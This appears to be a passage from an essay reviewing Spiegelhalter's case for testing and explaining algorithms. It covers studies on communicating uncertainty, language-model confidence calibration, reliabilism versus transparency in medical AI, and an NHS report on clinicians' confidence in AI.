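Spiegelhalter told the NeurIPS audience that "confident uncertainty" does not reduce trust in the source, because audiences expect it. Developers may nevertheless fear that an honest margin of error will put people off. Spiegelhalter and his colleagues at the Winton Centre later published their evidence in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total.

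In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed in the United Kingdom. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the statement.

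The researchers pooled their four online experiments. They measured each effect as the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Change in | With a numerical range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

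The fifth experiment altered a live article on the BBC News website. Among 1,531 readers, giving the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" alongside an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in it or in the statisticians.

Giving a numerical range hardly reduces trust in the source, unlike a vague warning. Admitting uncertainty never increased trust, but on O'Neill's view that is no reason to stop. Van der Bles and colleagues observe that the slight loss of trust in the numbers is partly appropriate, because readers had just learned that the figures were less exact than they looked.

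In the second experiment, though, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They seem to have noticed the margin of error without taking in its size, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. The team also acknowledges that the research was limited to the United Kingdom, and warns that people may react differently to uncertainty about the future or about their own health. That warning applies to a tool like Predict, which deals with both.

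### When a language model states its own confidence

Users can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage, so researchers can check its calibration much as Spiegelhalter checked the *Titanic* models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models. Some could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as a question about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed every answer and stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing with 25% confidence.

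Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were on average 88% confident and right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they had to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a year of it. They put that chance at 34.2% on average, when the true chance was 9.6%. Models built to reason at length did much better on this kind of task than ordinary chat models.

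Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, but the problem persists in some cases. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that on one narrow task, identifying a teenager's answer, five of six frontier models stated confidence levels that were no useful guide to whether they were right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation: a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but its stated confidence depends on a different and almost unrelated signal. The researchers improved calibration four- to sevenfold by adjusting the stated confidence to match the first signal. This requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

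Better calibration would help only if people responded to it sensibly. UC Irvine (2025) reports a study led by its cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged, but were no more accurate. Numerical confidence scores did lead people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often, but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

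The way an algorithm marks its uncertainty can affect people in ways that designers might not expect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Explanations may add little, since they made no difference to people's confidence in their decisions in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The roughly 200 participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, but only by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. A calibrated percentage is most useful when people have another way to settle doubtful cases, such as a further test or a colleague to ask.

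### Is reliability enough?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's output even if nobody understands how the algorithm produced it. Engineers usually try to make an opaque algorithm transparent by building a second one that displays the workings of the first, perhaps as a heat map or a decision tree. Durán and Jongsma think this only moves the problem to the second algorithm, because a doctor has no better reason to believe that the display is faithful than to believe the original output, and a third algorithm to explain the second would raise the same doubt.

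Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism, which holds that an output deserves belief if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imagined program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor can believe its output without following the calculations if there is evidence that the program is reliable. This evidence can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results survive changes to the model, the program's record in earlier use, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma apply this argument only to whether a doctor should believe an output, not to how the doctor should act on it. Two doctors may accept the same warning that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, and one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side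 effects.

The argument about displays is a good objection to add-on explanations such as LIME, which can misdescribe the algorithm they explain. It doesn't apply to GLADYS, because the table of points shows the calculation the algorithm itself performs.

Durán thinks reliability involves more than accuracy. He discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs and reported about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing the network's verdicts, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories have no basis in what researchers know about either. He therefore looks for two kinds of evidence besides technical performance, which are a sound connection with scientific knowledge and acceptance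 by other people after debate and attempts at replication.

This rules out the face classifier, but it also makes a good deal of transparency necessary again. Critics could object to Wu and Zhang's categories only because they knew what the network classified, what photographs it had learned from and how its makers had labelled them, all of which is part of global explanation. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out a similar tension in the original article, which says that justified trust does not require transparency and later calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

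Véliz and colleagues also worry about values. An opaque program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have traded length of life against pain, and neither doctor nor patient can find out how. Durán and Jongsma propose that such a system should rank suitable treatments and give their risks, so that the patient can choose. That helps, though the ranking still reflects somebody's view of what matters. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, instead emphasizes that the people a system affects may still get justice if they can challenge its decisions, even if nobody can fully understand it.

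Spiegelhalter accepts much of what the reliabilists want. His phases of testing produce the kinds of evidence they ask for, and he counts the results as part of global explanation, so a doctor who knows them has part of an explanation even without understanding the code. He goes further than the reliabilists by asking for randomised trials, which Durán and Jongsma's list does not specifically require. If surgeons remove a tumour that would never have caused harm, the patient does well and the diagnosis looks right. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

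The remaining disagreement is about whether a doctor needs to know why the algorithm reached its conclusion about a particular patient. A reliabilist can say no, but a process is reliable only over some range of cases, and the doctor needs a reason to think the patient falls within it. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has learned, correctly, to treat doubtful scans from one postcode as serious cancer because there is a toxic factory there. Five years later, the factory has closed and the algorithm is overdiagnosing. A system like GLADYS would list the postcode and its points among the patient's evidence, so a doctor who knew about the closure could discount it. With an opaque system, patients might continue to have needless surgery until someone monitoring the results noticed.

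## Who has used the article, and what have they made of it?

Within a month of the article's publication, John Naughton, a columnist for the British newspaper the *Observer*, discussed it in *The real test of an AI machine?* (2020), which he excerpted on his blog, Memex. He compared it with the European Commission's new white paper on regulating AI. He found the white paper "quite sensible" but thought it fell back on the usual phrases about human oversight, fairness, accountability and transparency. He had been longing for plain speaking and found it in Spiegelhalter's article.

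Spiegelhalter also cares about fairness, accountability and transparency, so the contrast is mainly that he uses questions. A developer can endorse "transparency" without doing anything, but one who is asked "Can other people understand it well enough to check it?" may have to answer no. Naughton chose for his headline the question of whether a machine can admit to not knowing something. Researchers can test this by giving an algorithm cases it should not judge and counting how often it declines to answer.

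### The NHS report on confidence

The fullest use of the article came from the English health service. In *Understanding healthcare workers’ confidence in AI*, Nix, Onisiforou and Painter (2022) asked what makes clinical staff more or less ready to rely on AI. They reviewed the literature and interviewed clinicians, developers, regulators and academics for the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, which was then responsible for training the workforce. They thank Spiegelhalter for feedback on parts of the text, so their approval of his ideas is not entirely independent.

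They cite the article when explaining how to raise confidence in a medical AI system. They propose using regulation, evidence from real use and careful introduction into hospitals to establish that the system is trustworthy. O'Neill would approve of putting the evidence first and letting confidence follow from it. The demand for evidence from real use also matches Spiegelhalter's third and fourth phases.

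A second citation, in Health Education England's *Factors affecting confidence in AI during CRDM* (the online version of a section on clinical reasoning and decision making), is looser. Nix and colleagues cite the article with two other works to support a list of things that affect clinicians' confidence, such as digital literacy, past experience with computers at work and fear of losing their role. Those factors help explain why clinicians believe an algorithm, whereas Spiegelhalter's article is about whether they should.

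Nix and colleagues prefer the word "confidence" to "trust". They define trust as a belief in a product's reliability and think it is usually all or nothing, whereas confidence comes in degrees. The contrast doesn't fit ordinary speech very well, since people trust a colleague more or less, and for some jobs but not others. But a doctor weighing an algorithm's output against a scan and a blood test does need a word that allows for degrees.

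Nix and colleagues then divide the problem into two steps. First, developers, regulators and hospitals establish that a system is trustworthy, and more confidence is better. Then a clinician has to decide how much confidence one output deserves for one patient, and more is not always better. They illustrate this second step with a graph that plots the clinician's actual confidence on the vertical axis against the confidence the case warrants on the horizontal axis, both from 0 to 100%. The ideal is the diagonal, where the two are equal. Clinicians above it rely on the output too much, and those below it too little.

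These steps closely resemble Spiegelhalter's distinction between claims about an algorithm and claims by it, although Nix and colleagues present the framework as the product of their reading and interviews. They add that the clinician may have information the algorithm never received. In one of their examples, an algorithm uses scans and demographic data to rate a man's risk of prostate cancer as high. The clinician's impression is different, and the man takes an unusual medicine that may change how his prostate looks on a scan. Even if the algorithm is generally excellent, the clinician is right to have less confidence in this score and should go back to the scan and the patient.

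Some invented figures show how a good algorithm can be so wrong about one man. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 men an 80% chance of cancer and 800 of them have it, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. Suppose also that 20 of the men take the medicine, and only 5 of those 20 have cancer. Among the other 980 men, 795 have cancer, or 81%, so the algorithm's figure is nearly right for them. But for a man who takes the medicine, the right figure is 25%. A calibration test on all 1,000 men together would not reveal the error, though an alert clinician might suspect it.

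The clinician would not know the 25% figure, though, because twenty men are too few for a reliable estimate, and in practice nobody may have thought to count them separately. So nobody can say exactly where a given case belongs on the graph, even though its diagonal is exact.

As a rule of thumb, interviewees suggested treating the output like the opinion of an outside specialist who has seen only some of the facts. A clinician then has to find out which facts the algorithm used. Nix and colleagues imagine a family doctor who submits a picture of a skin lesion from a patient with strong risk factors for skin cancer and gets the answer "benign". If the algorithm didn't use the risk factors, the doctor may have good reason to refer the patient anyway. If it already included them, a doctor who counts them again will refer too many people.

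Software can help by marking doubtful cases. In another of the report's examples, a system for finding lung tumours receives an X-ray of a patient who has had part of a lung removed. Its training data included no such images, and it warns the user that it is less reliable than normal in this case. Nix and colleagues also want developers to show that a system's probabilities are well calibrated before clinicians use them.

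Interviewees disagreed about how much uncertainty clinicians should see. Some always wanted the extra information. Others preferred a firm recommendation and wanted the system to refuse to give an opinion when its certainty was too low, the ability called for in Naughton's headline. These preferences don't show which display leads to better decisions, and Nix and colleagues call for more research.

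Nix and colleagues are more pessimistic about explanations than Spiegelhalter, who wants algorithms to account for individual conclusions. They describe a system that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and highlights the parts of the X-ray that were important to its prediction. It highlights the same regions for most patients, whether or not a lung has collapsed and wherever the problem is. The highlighting therefore gives a rough explanation of how the system works in general, which a clinician could easily mistake for an explanation of a particular prediction. Nix and colleagues think it may be safer to assume that single predictions from such systems can't be explained. They make a partial exception for a chest X-ray system that engineers redesigned from the start to compare each image with known cancers.

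### Who has to do the work?

O'Neill's approach leaves the work to the authority, whereas the main recommendation of the NHS report is to train the audience.

A 2020 survey of more than 1,000 NHS staff by the Health Foundation, a British charity, found that three-quarters had heard little or nothing about automation and AI. Interviewees thought that most healthcare workers could not ask meaningful questions about features such as stated uncertainty or the scope of the input data. Anyone can ask a supplier Spiegelhalter's questions, but the answers are of little use to someone who cannot judge them.

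The same three researchers set out a training plan four months later in *Developing healthcare workers’ confidence in AI* (2022). They sort staff by what they do with AI, not by profession, into five roles:

- Shapers set national policy.
- Drivers lead adoption in a region or hospital.
- Creators build and test systems.
- Embedders install and monitor them.
- Users work with them.

Everyone would get a basic education, people in each role would get advanced teaching suited to that role, and users would also get training on each product. One person can have several roles, such as a doctor who helps build a system and later uses it.

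Training cannot replace disclosure, however, because even a well-taught nurse has little to judge a product by if its supplier has published nothing useful about it. Spiegelhalter's question about who is responsible for an algorithm also had no settled answer in the NHS in 2022. Nix and colleagues found it unclear whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or whoever had approved the product would be legally liable for harm to a patient.

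Interviewees said that healthcare workers often take regulatory approval as proof that a product works in real clinics, a misunderstanding that fits Spiegelhalter's scheme well. The rules then in force dealt mainly with how manufacturers recorded their design decisions and testing, and less with evidence of clinical performance. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that an algorithm had approval and leave staff believing that it worked in clinics, which nobody had established.

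Low confidence in AI may waste resources and lead to worse care, as Nix and colleagues warn, but only when the system helps. Staff who ignore a bad system are protecting their patients, so the first step, establishing trustworthiness, has to come before any effort to raise confidence.

### Circulation among practitioners and academics

Elsewhere, people have mostly shared the article. FinRegLab, an American organisation that studies technology in financial services, has a three-sentence summary on its website. It presents the article as a response to concerns about the ethical use of AI, which obscures Spiegelhalter's point that whether to believe the claims may be a more basic issue. Tim Adams posted the abstract for colleagues in local government on Knowledge Hub, a site where British public servants share documents, in an entry last updated in June 2022. The patient-safety site pslhub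 reprints the passage on policing. These entries show that people in three fields thought the article worth reading, but none describes a bank, council or hospital that tested an algorithm in four phases as a result.

A *Financial Times* columnist, in a piece that The Irish Times reprinted in September 2022, endorses the four phases of testing for public policy and the workplace, and credits the plan to Spiegelhalter without naming the article. Among other reasons, the columnist argues that talk of AI destroying humanity makes people complacent about ordinary failures, such as the satnav that directed a driver towards a cliff edge in 2009, and that phased testing could guard against both.

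The academic survey *Trust in AI* (2024) lists the article in its references, along with "Accountability in AI: Promoting Greater Societal Trust" and "Examining the Effect of Explanation on Satisfaction and Trust in AI Diagnostic Systems". Judging by those titles, some of the other works listed differ from Spiegelhalter's in aim, since they seek greater trust, which O'Neill rejects as a goal.

Jones, Thornton and Wyatt (2021) also distinguish trust from trustworthiness in *Enhancing trust in clinical decision support systems*, which presents a framework for developers. They took the distinction from O'Neill, on whom Spiegelhalter also builds, rather than from his article. Jones and Thornton work in law schools, and Wyatt was one of the researchers who reviewed the abdominal-pain tools in 2006.

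### Fairness, power and refusal

Naughton, the *Financial Times* columnist and the NHS researchers all cite Spiegelhalter in agreement. Hanhart and Zohar, who criticise the phrase "trustworthy AI", object that an algorithm has no commitments to break, but they are responding to the regulators, editorials and medical curricula that use the word "trust" freely, not to Spiegelhalter in particular.

A reader could still complain that Spiegelhalter says too little about fairness, power and consent. The complaint is weak on fairness, which is the subject of one of the six questions in his 2018 talk. It is stronger on consent, because none of the six questions is about whether a person may refuse to have an algorithm assess them, and he moves quickly in the abstract from ethical use to whether people should believe the claims.

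The *Financial Times* columnist discusses power, using tools that predict reoffending as an example. The invented police tool described earlier flagged 260 of 1,000 people and caught 80 of the 100 who would reoffend. Suppose a stricter cut-off flags only 100 people and catches 50 of the reoffenders. It spares 130 people a false alarm but misses 30 more reoffenders. A statistician can describe both options honestly and in detail, but no test can show which is better. The columnist thinks that politicians, and indirectly their voters, have to make that judgement.

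A columnist reports Spiegelhalter's observation that there is no practical difference between judges who use an algorithm and judges who follow sentencing guidelines. It matters, though, that the guidelines are public, clearly understood and open to democratic debate. Compas, an American system for predicting reoffending, fails this test because its owner treats the factors behind its scores as company property, so voters cannot debate them. The columnist adds that publishing an algorithm's workings is not enough if they are too complex to follow, which is O'Neill's requirement that disclosure be intelligible.

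The columnist's other example is the algorithm that the British government used to assign exam grades during the pandemic and abandoned after a public outcry. The columnist argues that if officials had disclosed earlier how it worked, opposition would have emerged in time for them to find a more acceptable method. This is plausible, because developers can test a grading algorithm on an earlier year's results to measure how often it gives a pupil the wrong grade, but they cannot learn from that test how many wrong grades the public will accept.

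Debate of this kind gives citizens a say in the rules but doesn't let any individual opt out. A patient can usually decline a licensed drug, however good its trial results, but a person under arrest is much less able to decline a risk score, and good results in all four phases would not change that.
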